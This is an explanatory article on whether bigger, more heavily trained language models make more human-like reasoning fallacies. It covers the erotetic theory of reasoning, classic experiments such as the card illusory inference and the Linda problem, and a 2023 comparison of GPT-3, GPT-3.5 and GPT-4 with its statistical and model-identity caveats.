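# Do larger and more heavily trained language models make more human-like reasoning errors?

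## What does it mean to say that bigger models reason more like people, mistakes included?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text, mainly from text that people wrote. People repeatedly make certain reasoning mistakes in much the same way, and psychologists have catalogued these mistakes since the 1960s. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) proposes that as a model gets better at approximating human common sense, it will also get better at reproducing the mistakes that common sense leads to.

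Their opening example is a card problem. A hand of cards holds at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. The hand holds an ace. What, if anything, follows?

Most people answer that there is a queen, but this does not follow from the two statements. Both are true of a hand with an ace, a king, a jack and no queen. The first is true because the hand has the king and the jack, and the second is true because it has the ace. The answer still does not follow if "or" means "one or the other but not both", because this hand has the king-and-jack pair but not the ace-and-queen pair.

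In *Illusory inferences*, Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015) gave 120 people online four problems of this form and asked them to type whatever they thought followed. Between 90% and 94% drew the invalid conclusion, depending on the cards. The same people worked on four similar-looking control problems. In one, the hand holds an ace and a king, or else a queen and a jack, and there is no ace. Only 13% or 14% wrote anything invalid on the controls.

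### Fallacies and slips

Carelessness cannot explain that gap. Slips, such as misreading a card, should be about as common in the control problems and should not favor any particular wrong answer. Psychologists of reasoning use "fallacy" to mean a systematic error, where many people give the same wrong answer to the same problem. A human-like fallacy is a wrong answer of the kind people tend to give. "There is a queen" counts as one, but "There is no ace" does not, because hardly anyone gives that answer even though it is just as wrong.

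Some critics of this research have argued that the errors are only slips by people who can reason perfectly well. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested this idea by giving the same people four kinds of reasoning test (described in Hitchcock 2000). If mistakes were random, a person's score on one kind wouldn't help predict their score on another. Stanovich and West found modest but highly significant correlations for every pair of tests except one, so the errors can't all be slips. The correlations don't show which errors are fallacies. Finding that out requires looking at the wrong answers themselves, as in the card experiment.

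Testing whether a language model makes human-like errors requires a rule for deciding which wrong answers count. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a human-like error if it does not follow from the premises and the erotetic theory of reasoning predicts that people would accept it. That theory, developed by Koralus and colleagues, describes thinking as raising and answering questions. The rule is precise enough for a computer to apply, but it can count an answer as human-like even if nobody has tested that problem on people.

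### The classic problems

The tests of language models draw on a small stock of older experiments.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the card selection task in 1966. In the version that Koralus and Wang-Maścianica used, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the four visible faces show E, C, 4 and 5. Which cards must one turn over to find out whether every card with an E has a 4 on its back? The E, plainly. But also the 5, because an E behind it would break the rule. Most people leave the 5 alone. (Turning the 4 is pointless: no letter on its back could break the rule.)

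In the Linda problem, people read that Linda is 31, outspoken and bright, and that she studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 85% of the 142 students asked in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) chose it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

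A syllogism draws a conclusion from two statements about classes of things. Belief bias is the tendency to judge such an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "Everything with an engine needs oil; cars need oil; so cars have engines" sounds acceptable, but an argument of the same form about hinges is obviously bad. People also make mistakes when believability isn't a factor. If they are told that some blue cards are textured and that all square cards are blue, they tend to conclude, wrongly, that some square cards are textured. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) points out that the great majority of people answer some syllogisms wrongly, and that this could be a problem for models that learn from human text.

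Framing, anchoring and the decoy effect work differently, because no single answer need be wrong.

- **Framing** is a change in people's choices when only the wording of the options changes. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica give the case of someone who has saved some money for fun. People are more likely to buy an entertaining video if the alternative reads "don't buy it" than if it reads "save the money for other purchases", although not buying leaves the money free in both cases.
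- **Anchoring** is the pull of an arbitrary starting number. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect.
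- **The decoy effect** is the influence of an option that nobody wants. A magazine offers a web subscription for $59 and a print-and-web subscription for $125. Add print alone for $125, which no one picks, and more people choose the $125 bundle.

Paying $125 for a magazine is a legitimate choice by itself. The error is a difference between the answers to two versions of a question, so a tester has to ask both and compare the answers.

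### What makes a model bigger, or more heavily trained

A language model is essentially a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model's size is how many it has. Developers usually train larger models on more text and with more computation, so comparisons between small and large models tend to reflect differences in training as well as size.

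In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was pretrained on hundreds of billions of words from websites, books and articles. A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests paired with good replies, which makes it more likely to answer.

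In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind of answer raters prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the raters with a program that can verify a result, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests. Developers rely heavily on this method to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

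The training stages reward different kinds of answers, which matters a great deal for human-like fallacies. Pretraining rewards whatever people would have written. RLHF rewards what raters like, and a rater who believes that the hand contains a queen may well prefer an answer that says so. A program that checks the logic would mark that answer wrong, no matter how many people agreed with it.

### The hypothesis and its two readings

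Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argued that a system trained to approximate common-sense thinking from human text should show familiar human fallacies, even if the text contains far more good reasoning than bad. In their view, the same process produces people's sound judgments and their fallacies, so a system that approximates the judgments more closely should also approximate the fallacies more closely. They expected both greater size and more training, including RLHF, to bring models closer to human thinking in this way. They tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT models, and the later two produced more human-like fallacies than the first. They then wrote that larger and more advanced models "may develop a tendency toward more human-like mistakes".

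That phrase has two meanings. It can mean more mistakes of the human-like kind, or it can mean mistakes that are, on the whole, more human-like. Each meaning has its own measure:

- The **fallacy rate** is the number of human-like fallacies divided by the number of all problems asked.
- The **fallacy share** is the number of human-like fallacies divided by the number of wrong answers.

Richardson and colleagues use "fallacy rate" for the second quantity, the share. But Koralus and Wang-Maścianica reported fallacies as a percentage of all their problems, which is the rate as defined above.

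Suppose two models each answer 100 problems. The weaker model gets 60 wrong, and 12 of those errors are human-like. The stronger model gets 20 wrong, and 8 of those errors are human-like.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Human-like fallacies | 12 | 8 |
| Other errors | 48 | 12 |
| Fallacy rate | 12% | 8% |
| Fallacy share | 20% | 40% |

The fallacy share doubles while the fallacy rate falls by a third, because the strong model makes only a third fewer human-like errors but three quarters fewer errors of other kinds. The fallacy rate equals the fallacy share multiplied by the overall error rate (20% of 60% is 12% for the weak model, and 40% of 20% is 8% for the strong one). The strong model's fallacy rate would exceed the weak model's 12% only if more than 12 of its 20 errors were human-like, a share above 60%.

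A rising share is much weaker evidence than a rising rate, because the share can rise even if the model commits fewer fallacies of every kind. A rising rate means that the better model gives the typical human wrong answer on such problems more often than the worse one did.

### Why a user should care about both

The overall error rate matters most to someone who acts on a model's answers without checking them. The share of those errors that are typical human mistakes starts to matter when a person reviews the answers.

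The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes language model errors that people would normally avoid from those that copy human biases. A reviewer is likely to notice the first kind, but the second looks right to the reviewer for the same reason it looks right to everyone else. In the extreme case, a reviewer would miss every human-like error and catch all the others, stopping 48 of the weak model's 60 wrong answers (80%) but only 12 of the strong model's 20 (60%). Fewer wrong answers would get through with the strong model, 8 against 12, but the improvement is much smaller than the drop from 60 errors to 20 would suggest, and each hour of review would catch fewer errors.

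Real reviewers do not reach that extreme, but some come close. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students a valid argument about Linda and an invalid one that appealed only to her resemblance to a feminist, and 65% found the invalid argument more convincing. Expertise in the subject did not help much either. In the same work, practising physicians ranked the symptoms that a patient was likely to have. In 91% of direct comparisons, they rated an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. Richardson and colleagues name medical diagnosis, legal analysis and decision support as the settings where human-like errors need most attention.

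When a person and a model make the same error, their agreement can make the person more confident in it. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1974 that people feel more confident when several pieces of information support the same conclusion, even if the pieces agree only because they overlap. Overlapping pieces support a less accurate prediction than independent ones would. A doctor whose hunch matches a model's answer may take the match as confirmation, even if they agree only because both made the same conjunction error.

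But reviewers can improve. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted another group of physicians with their conjunction errors, the physicians did not defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% committed the fallacy in a version of the Linda problem that set the two statements side by side. Wording also matters. When asked for percentages of men in a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one, which is impossible. The share of students making this error fell to 25% when the question was how many of 100 men were in each group. A reviewer who knows which fallacies to look for and restates the problem before judging the answer can catch errors that a quick reading would miss.

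## Why might good reasoning and fallacies come from the same source?

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica took their prediction from the erotetic theory of reasoning (ETR), where "erotetic" means "having to do with questions". In *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* (2013), Koralus and Mascarenhas set out the first version, which covered reasoning with "and", "or", "not" and "if". They argued that people reason primarily to answer questions, and to settle each one as soon as possible, rather than to be logically valid. This often gets people to a correct conclusion quickly, but it also leads them to infer a queen in the card problem.

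### From premises to conclusions

ETR represents each premise as a set of alternatives. "There is an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack" becomes {ace and queen; king and jack}. Each alternative lists only what the premise mentions, so the second leaves open whether the hand also holds an ace. A set with two or more alternatives works like a question about which one is the actual situation. "There is an ace" has only one alternative, so it raises no question.

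The reasoner treats the next premise as the strongest possible answer to the open question. In the current form of the rule, given by Richardson and colleagues, the reasoner keeps the alternatives that share the most atomic statements with the new premise and drops the rest. An atomic statement is one that isn't made by joining smaller statements, such as "there is an ace". In ETR, "there is no ace" is a different atomic statement. In symbols, if Γ is the set of alternatives and A(Δ) is the set of atomic statements in the new premise Δ, the reasoner keeps each γ in Γ for which |γ ∩ A(Δ)| is largest. All tied alternatives stay, so if none overlaps with the premise, none is dropped. (Under the 2013 rule, the reasoner kept any alternative that overlapped at all with a simple answer, which makes no difference in the examples below.) The reasoner then adds the new information to the remaining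 alternatives and accepts whatever holds in all of them.

The card problem goes like this:

1. The first premise gives {ace and queen; king and jack}.
2. "There is an ace" shares one atomic statement with the first alternative and none with the second.
3. The reasoner drops "king and jack".
4. Only "ace and queen" remains, so the reasoner concludes that there is a queen.

The third step is the mistake, because a hand with a king and a jack can also hold an ace.

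Almost everyone gets this argument right: if there is an ace, there is a king; there is an ace; so there is a king. Logicians call this form modus ponens. The first premise gives two alternatives, {ace and king; no ace}. "There is an ace" overlaps only with the first, so the reasoner drops "no ace" and concludes that there is a king. The reasoner applies the same rule as before, but dropping the alternative causes no error here because it contradicts the new premise.

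When the second premise is instead "there is a king", with the same "if" premise, the rule again leaves only "ace and king", and the reasoner concludes that there is an ace. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since the hand could hold a king without an ace. The same rule applied to the same "if" premise can therefore give a valid or an invalid conclusion, depending on the second premise.

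The theory also predicts that some valid arguments will be hard. Suppose the second premise is "there is no king". It overlaps with neither alternative, so both stay, and the first alternative now contains both "king" and "no king". To reach the valid conclusion that there is no ace, the reasoner has to take the extra step of noticing the contradiction and deleting that alternative. Koralus and Mascarenhas cite earlier experiments in which people found this form, modus tollens, harder than modus ponens. They also note that people accept the valid argument "John or Mary will come; John won't; so Mary will" less often than they accept the card fallacy.

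### Further questions and erotetic equilibrium

A reasoner can avoid the card fallacy by asking "is there an ace?" before hearing the second premise. The ace-and-queen alternative already answers that question. The king-and-jack alternative does not, so it splits in two, which gives {ace and queen; ace, king and jack; king and jack but no ace}. "There is an ace" now overlaps equally with the first two alternatives. Both stay, only one of them has a queen, and "there is a queen" no longer follows. (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica work through the same step, but a slip in their text puts "king" where it should have "queen".)

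The modus ponens conclusion still follows when we ask these questions. Both alternatives already specify whether there is an ace, so asking about the ace changes nothing. Asking about the king splits "no ace" into two cases, but the second premise rules out both because neither has an ace.

A conclusion is in erotetic equilibrium if it would survive any further question the reasoner might raise. In the modus ponens argument, "there is a king" is in equilibrium, but "there is a queen" in the card problem is not. To be right, people only need to reach a conclusion that such questions would not overturn. They don't need to ask the questions, and with modus ponens they rarely do.

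Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that if a reasoner asks about every atomic statement in each premise just before accepting it, every conclusion the reasoner draws is valid by ordinary logic. After those questions, every alternative contains either the statement or its negation, for each statement asked about. An alternative that doesn't overlap with the new premise must then contradict it, so the rule can safely drop that alternative. They also proved that this method can reach every valid conclusion.

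Koralus's 2022 book *Reason and Inquiry* extended the theory to quantifiers (words such as "some" and "every"), probability and choice, with similar guarantees. In his 2023 *Review of Philipp Koralus' Reason and Inquiry*, the philosopher Daniel Hoek explains that one of these guarantees, the theorem in the book's second chapter, is not quite true as stated, but holds if the definition of updating covers only premises that the reasoner has already accepted.

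Equilibrium is hard to reach because each question can double the number of alternatives. Asking about all four cards turns the first premise of the card problem into seven alternatives, and Koralus and Mascarenhas estimate that people can keep at most five to seven in mind. That would explain why people skip questions they are able to ask.

### The evidence from people

The card experiment was a stricter version of an older one. In 2004 the psychologists Clare Walsh and Philip Johnson-Laird told people that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching TV, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. They added that Jane is kneeling by the fire. About 90% of the answers were wrong, and most people concluded that Jane is watching TV. The fallacy was just as common with cards, even though "an ace" in one sentence need not be the same card as "an ace" in the next. This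 suggests that people don't make the error simply because both sentences are about Jane.

Mascarenhas and Koralus also gave the card problems to a second group of 120 people with the premises reversed, so that "there is an ace" came first. ETR predicts fewer errors in this order, because people can't easily treat a statement as the answer to a question that nobody has raised yet. The fallacy rate fell from 90–94% to 81–84%.

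That result supports the theory only in part. Applied strictly, the rule predicts no fallacy in the reversed order, because combining "ace" with the second premise gives {ace and queen; ace, king and jack}, and "queen" does not follow. Yet more than four in five people made the error. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggested that these people saw that nothing new followed and then went through the premises again in the other order, but the experiment did not test this.

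The same fallacy appears with quantifiers. On this theory, "some pilot writes poems" works like a long "or" statement about all the pilots, so adding "John is a pilot" should tempt people to conclude that John writes poems. Mascarenhas and Koralus tested 977 people using unfamiliar biological terms, so that expectations about pilots wouldn't affect the answers. When told that some thermotogum stains gram-negative and that maritima is a thermotogum, about 40% accepted that maritima stains gram-negative. Reversing the premises reduced the errors here too. The fallacy was about twice as common with "every". When told that every boy or every girl is coming to the party and that John is coming, about 82% agreed that Bill is coming.

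Richardson and colleagues use an example that mixes both kinds. The first premise is that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, but 60% of people said it does.

ETR has also predicted a fallacy that nobody had reported. Koralus and Mascarenhas told 20 people that John and Mary will come to the party, or Bill and Sue will. All 20 accepted that if John comes, Mary will too, although John might come with Bill and Sue but without Mary. Thirteen had made no mistakes on the control problems, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The sample was very small, though.

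These fallacies make up from about 40% to more than 90% of answers. The answer rule predicts which wrong conclusion people will be tempted to draw, but not how many will draw it.

### Linda, the video and the magazine

Koralus and his colleagues explain errors about probability and choice in the same way. In the Linda problem, the alternatives are "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist", and the description of Linda serves as the answer. It fits the second alternative better, so people prefer that one. They would see that the first alternative includes the second only if they also asked whether a bank teller might or might not be a feminist.

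The description never mentions feminism, so literally counting shared statements would give neither alternative an advantage. Something has to link a concern about discrimination to being a feminist.

Sablé-Meyer and Mascarenhas (2022), in *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction*, studied links of this kind in deductive problems. One group rated how strongly the situation in one sentence depended causally on the situation in another, and those ratings predicted almost perfectly how often a second group committed the fallacy. People were responding to real-world connections between the sentences rather than to exact repetition. This makes it more plausible that the card problem and the Linda problem share a cause, but also means that counting identical statements is at best a simplification of what people do.

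The video purchase is an example of opportunity-cost neglect, the failure to consider what else one could do with the money. The saver treats the goal of having fun as the answer to "buy the video or don't buy it?". Buying the video is fun, whereas "don't buy it" mentions no fun. If the saver asks what else the money could pay for, the second option includes other kinds of fun, and the video loses its advantage. The wording "save the money for other purchases" prompts the saver to ask that question.

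In the magazine example, the reader wonders whether the web, print or bundle subscription is best. The only easy comparison is between print and the bundle, and the bundle is better at the same price. That fact matches only the answer "the bundle is best", so the reader drops the other two, although nothing has shown that the bundle beats the web subscription. Hoek presents this analysis, by Koralus and the computer scientist Sean Moss, alongside the card fallacy, which has the same form.

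### Rival explanations

ETR grew out of the mental model theory of Johnson-Laird and others, which holds that people reason by picturing the situations that would make the premises true. According to Kunze, Khemlani and colleagues, these mental models represent what is true but not what is false, which leads to systematic errors. In the card problem, people picture an ace with a queen and a king with a jack. They match "ace" to the first picture and don't consider a king and a jack without the queen.

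The two theories suggest similar remedies. *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning* reports that people did as well on the misleading problems as on the controls after being instructed to work through the case where the first premise is true and the second false, and then the reverse. Mental model theory predicts this result because the instructions make people consider falsity. ETR also predicts an improvement, because the instructions make people consider more alternatives.

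Premise order distinguishes the theories better. Under mental model theory, matching a fact to a picture should work equally well in either order, so it doesn't explain the drop in errors in the card data. Mascarenhas and Koralus argue that the theory's other procedure for combining premises doesn't predict the drop either, though they accept that its supporters could revise the theory. But ETR needs an extra assumption to explain why the drop was so small.

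Heuristic accounts differ more sharply from ETR. In these accounts, errors come from mental shortcuts, such as judging Linda by how much she resembles a typical feminist. In dual-process theories, fast, intuitive thinking produces such judgments, and slower, deliberate thinking can correct them. If each shortcut is a separate habit, the Linda error and the card error may have little in common with each other or with correct reasoning.

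An advantage of ETR is that it explains how people can come to see their own mistakes. Hoek says many theories of fallacy are weak on this point. If people simply followed a bad rule, such as affirming the consequent, they could use the same rule to defend it, and it's unclear how they would discover that it was bad. According to ETR, a friend can help them see the mistake just by raising the right question. Dual-process theories also have an answer, since deliberate thinking can overrule intuition, but they still need to explain how deliberate thinking gets things right.

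Hoek's main complaint is that the theory in Koralus's book is too complex. Each new area brings further definitions, some half a page long, and the notation makes many of the claims hard to check. Hoek also notes that each example needs its own assumptions before it fits the pattern. For instance, the book gives Wason's card task its own procedure. It is easier to explain the known fallacies with a theory that can be adjusted to fit each one.

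Koralus and colleagues partly addressed this complaint in 2025 by publishing PyETR, software that calculates the theory's predictions automatically. Anyone can use it to generate new problems and check whether people or models give the predicted answers. It does not show whether the assumptions behind those predictions are right. Even so, Hoek was persuaded that some of the parallels between fallacies in logic, probability and choice are real, whether or not one accepts the whole theory.

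### Learning fallacies from correct examples

The theories have different implications for a system that learns to reason from human text. If nearly all the reasoning in that text is correct, the system could get those examples right by following either the ETR rule or a stricter rule that drops an alternative only if it contradicts the new premise.

| Premises | Keep what overlaps most with the new premise | Drop only what contradicts it |
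|---|---|---|
| If there is an ace, there is a king. There is an ace. | King (valid) | King (valid) |
| If there is an ace, there is a king. There is a king. | Ace (fallacy) | Nothing new |
| Ace and queen, or king and jack. There is an ace. | Queen (fallacy) | Nothing new |

Examples like the first row would fit both rules, no matter how many the learner saw. A learner that settled on the first rule would make no errors on these examples but would still commit the card fallacy on its first card problem. A learner could therefore pick up bad reasoning from examples of good reasoning. To tell the rules apart, the learner needs examples like the other two rows, in which a writer resists the tempting conclusion.

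The argument shows that fallacies can come from correct examples, not that they must. The first row gives no reason to prefer either rule. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica expected a learner to end up with something like the first rule because they believe it is the one people use.

If errors come from separate heuristics, a learner could pick up sound reasoning from correct examples without acquiring the shortcut behind the Linda error. But correct examples could also teach the shortcut, which makes the contrast with a shared source less clear. Shortcuts often give the right answer, since an animal that looks like a dog, for example, usually is one. Text full of such correct judgments could teach a learner to judge by resemblance, and the learner would then get the Linda problem wrong too.

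If one process produces all of these errors, a learner that gets closer to human judgment should pick up many fallacies together, along with the matching valid inferences, whereas if separate heuristics produce them, each fallacy could appear or disappear on its own, depending on how often writers of the training text used that shortcut.

Mental model theory makes almost the same prediction as ETR, since it also explains both correct reasoning and fallacies by a single way of representing premises. Human-like fallacies in a language model would therefore not show that ETR is the right theory of human reasoning. Fewer fallacies when the premises are reversed would be stronger evidence for ETR, and researchers have since run that test on models.

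Under ETR, training that brings a model closer to people's quick judgments should produce more fallacies, while training that rewards it for checking alternatives it would otherwise drop should produce fewer. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica also expected that prompting a model to consider broader questions would reduce fallacies, just as it should for people.

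## What did the first test, on GPT-3 to GPT-4, find?

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica compared it with two earlier OpenAI models, which they called GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 made nearly twice as many human-like fallacies as GPT-3 when asked what followed from a set of premises, but almost the same number when asked whether a particular conclusion followed. GPT-4 also got more problems right.

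### The 61 problems

The test set, ETR61, consists of the main examples in Koralus's *Reason and Inquiry*, with some new variations. It covers logic, probability and choice, and includes Wason's selection task, the Linda problem and the magazine subscription problem. ETR predicts that people will answer some of the problems correctly and commit fallacies on others. Psychologists had tested many of these problems on people. For the rest, ETR's predictions are the only evidence of how people would answer. A wrong answer counted as human-like whenever ETR predicted it.

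Most of the problems kept the wording of the original experiments. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica reworded some because the models resisted making recommendations, and others because the training data might have contained the famous versions. They made only changes that left ETR's prediction the same.

They put each problem to each model in two ways, starting a new conversation every time:

- **Production.** They gave the premises and asked, "What, if anything, follows?" The model had to come up with a conclusion.
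- **Endorsement.** They gave the same premises and asked, "Does it follow that X?", where X was the answer ETR predicts.

They adapted both questions for problems about probability and choice.

The marking was generous. A correct answer anywhere in the response counted as correct, even if the justification was nonsense, as GPT-3's often was. On probability problems, a model could earn credit for using the right method even if it got the arithmetic wrong. On choice problems, it had to make the same choice when the options were worded differently. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica acknowledge that these rules inflated GPT-3's score, so the later models probably improved on GPT-3 by more than the measured difference.

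Another rule may have affected the count of fallacies. If a production answer implied the predicted conclusion without stating it, the researchers asked a follow-up question. This gave the model another chance to state that conclusion, right or wrong, and models that write longer answers may have had more of these chances. The paper gives no figure for how often the researchers asked a follow-up.

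### Fallacies rose first, accuracy later

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in production | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Correct in endorsement | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| Correct in both | 30% | 30% | 59% |
| Fallacy produced | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Fallacy endorsed | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Fallacy produced or endorsed | 26% | 43% | 36% |

In production, the number of fallacies rose from 11 of 61 to 20 and then 21. If GPT-3 and GPT-4 were equally prone to fallacies, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 70 tries (p = 0.014). Koralus and Wang-Maścianica report this result in their abstract, and it shows that the fallacy rate rose, not only the fallacy share.

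The endorsement results are much weaker. Endorsed fallacies went from 11 for GPT-3 to 14 for GPT-3.5 and then to 12 for GPT-4, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Counting a problem if the model either produced or endorsed the fallacy gives 16, 26 and 22. GPT-3.5 was significantly worse than GPT-3 on this combined measure, but GPT-4 was not (p = 0.16).

GPT-4 also produced significantly more fallacies than it endorsed. The published percentages imply that it both produced and endorsed the fallacy on 11 problems, only produced it on 10, and only endorsed it on one. So for nearly half the fallacies it produced, GPT-4 gave a different verdict when the question named the conclusion. People's results often depend on the form of the question too. A user could have easily caught some of these errors by asking the model directly whether the conclusion follows.

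Accuracy and human-like error both rose from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but no single step brought a significant rise in both. Almost all the extra fallacies appeared between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, where production accuracy fell from 56% to 48%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accuracy improved on every measure, while the fallacy rate hardly changed in production and fell slightly in endorsement.

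### Almost no other errors left

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica did not report the fallacy share, but the counts below can be worked out from their percentages for production. With 61 problems, each rounded percentage matches only one whole number of problems.

| Answers produced | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 29 | 39 |
| Human-like fallacy | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Other error | 16 | 12 | 1 |
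| Fallacy share | 41% | 63% | 95% |

GPT-4 made only one error that ETR did not predict, compared with 16 for GPT-3. The drop of 15 in these errors corresponds to five more correct answers and ten more fallacies. A model can therefore become both more accurate and more prone to fallacies when it stops giving odd answers and, on many of the same kinds of problem, gives the answer that tempts people instead.

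The choice of problems probably helped make GPT-4's share so high. Many of the examples are in Koralus's book because they have a tempting wrong answer that ETR explains. Once a model stops making random mistakes, most of its remaining errors will be on problems like these, which have few other plausible wrong answers. The same model might have a much lower share on ordinary logic exercises.

The same calculation on the endorsement figures gives shares of 34%, 48% and 71%, so GPT-4's mistakes were more human-like than GPT-3's here too. The share doubled between the two models because wrong answers of all kinds fell from 32 to 17, while the number of fallacies rose by only one.

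### Signs of the predicted process

Some of GPT-4's written answers resembled the reasoning that ETR describes. On the problem about Jane and Mark, GPT-4 wrote that because Jane is kneeling by the fire, "the first part of the statement is true", and concluded that she is looking at the TV.

Premise order also affected GPT-4's answer to one card problem. It produced the fallacy when given "an ace and a queen, or else a king and a ten" followed by "there is a king", but not when the premises were reversed. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica present these cases as suggestive and warn readers to interpret them cautiously. One pair of answers could easily differ by chance.

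They then tested whether broader questions would reduce fallacies. For each model, they took only the problems on which it had made an error that came directly from ETR's basic question-and-answer step. That left 8 problems for GPT-3, 17 for GPT-3.5 and 19 for GPT-4. They repeated each problem with two different instructions in front of it:

- The control instruction told the model to reason step by step.
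- The ETR instruction told it to list the premises, turn each premise into a question, and then reason step by step from both lists while keeping track of the alternatives.

| Fallacies removed | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instruction | 4 of 8 | 4 of 17 | 8 of 19 |
| ETR instruction | 4 of 8 | 14 of 17 | 7 of 19 |

The ETR instruction worked far better than the other instruction on GPT-3.5 (p = 0.0045), but had no advantage on GPT-3 or GPT-4. The models had already got all these problems wrong once, so they would probably have got some right on a second attempt without a new instruction. The study did not test how many. Such chance corrections should have helped both instructions equally, though, so they don't explain the gap on GPT-3.5.

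The result for GPT-4 fits the theory poorly. GPT-4 gave the most ETR-predicted answers, so if its fallacies came from not asking questions, the ETR instruction should have helped it more than a general request to reason step by step did. However, the instruction was only a rough version of what ETR recommends. Under the theory, conclusions are guaranteed to be valid only if the reasoner asks about each atomic statement ("is there an ace?"), and a model can turn a premise into a question without doing that. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica call their instruction simplistic and the evidence preliminary.

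They also doubted that more training on ordinary human text would fix the fallacies, since the text would contain the same patterns of thought. They proposed using ETR to generate many fallacy-prone problems with correct solutions, and training models on those.

### Which model was "GPT-3"?

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica wrote that these results fit what they expected from greater size and more training, including RLHF. The model they tested as "GPT-3" was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022, not the original 2020 model, which had only been pretrained.

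This model had already been trained with RLHF. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) classifies it as having both instruction tuning and RLHF. Scale AI, which supplied the human feedback, also describes it as an RLHF model in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*

OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, supports this account. It puts text-davinci-003 under "InstructGPT models", the family that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and the untuned model, davinci, under "Base GPT models". The heading alone isn't proof, because it also covers text-davinci-002, which had no reinforcement learning, according to Scale AI. But The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reports that Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described text-davinci-003 as largely equivalent to the earlier InstructGPT models, which learned from human feedback.

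The study's GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) said it had fine-tuned this model from one in the GPT-3.5 series, using the same RLHF methods as for InstructGPT but collecting the data slightly differently. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples. OpenAI's index of models for researchers also put text-davinci-003 in the GPT-3.5 series, according to an answer in Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*. The two models were therefore closely related. Labelling text-davinci-003 "GPT-3" was an easy mistake to make at the time, and Scale AI made it too.

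So the study includes no model without RLHF and can't show the effect of adding it. The jump from 11 fallacies to 20 was between two models that both had RLHF. Training on conversations may have caused the jump, which would still fit the idea that more human-guided training brings more human-like fallacies. The cause may instead be some other difference between the models that OpenAI didn't disclose.

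Greater size is an even less certain explanation, because the ChatGPT model may have been the smaller of the two. OpenAI began selling access to it in March 2023 at a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the lower cost to "system-wide optimizations", which could mean a smaller model, more efficient software or both.

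Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found a way to estimate the model's size from its output probabilities. Before a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, it condenses its calculations into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The length of that list limits how the probabilities can vary, so they could estimate the length from nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities. Their raw figure was 4,600 to 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would push the estimate up. Most known models with embeddings of that length have about 7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the original GPT-3.

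This estimate may not match the full size of the model in the fallacy study. Finlayson and colleagues tested a version from early 2024, and OpenAI may have changed the model since that study. Their figure also covers only the parameters active at one time, and some models have many more. Still, the estimate makes it doubtful that the newer model was larger at the one step where fallacies clearly increased. The fallacy rate stayed about the same at the next step, to GPT-4, and OpenAI had not released that model's size either.

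OpenAI offered an untuned model, davinci, until January 2024, so Koralus and Wang-Maścianica could have tested it instead, but such models are hard to test with open questions. Itzhak and colleagues found in early trials that pretrained models kept generating questions instead of answers, so they compared the probabilities the models gave to a fixed list of answers. That method would have suited the endorsement condition, where the answer is yes or no, but not the production condition, where the increase in fallacies appeared.

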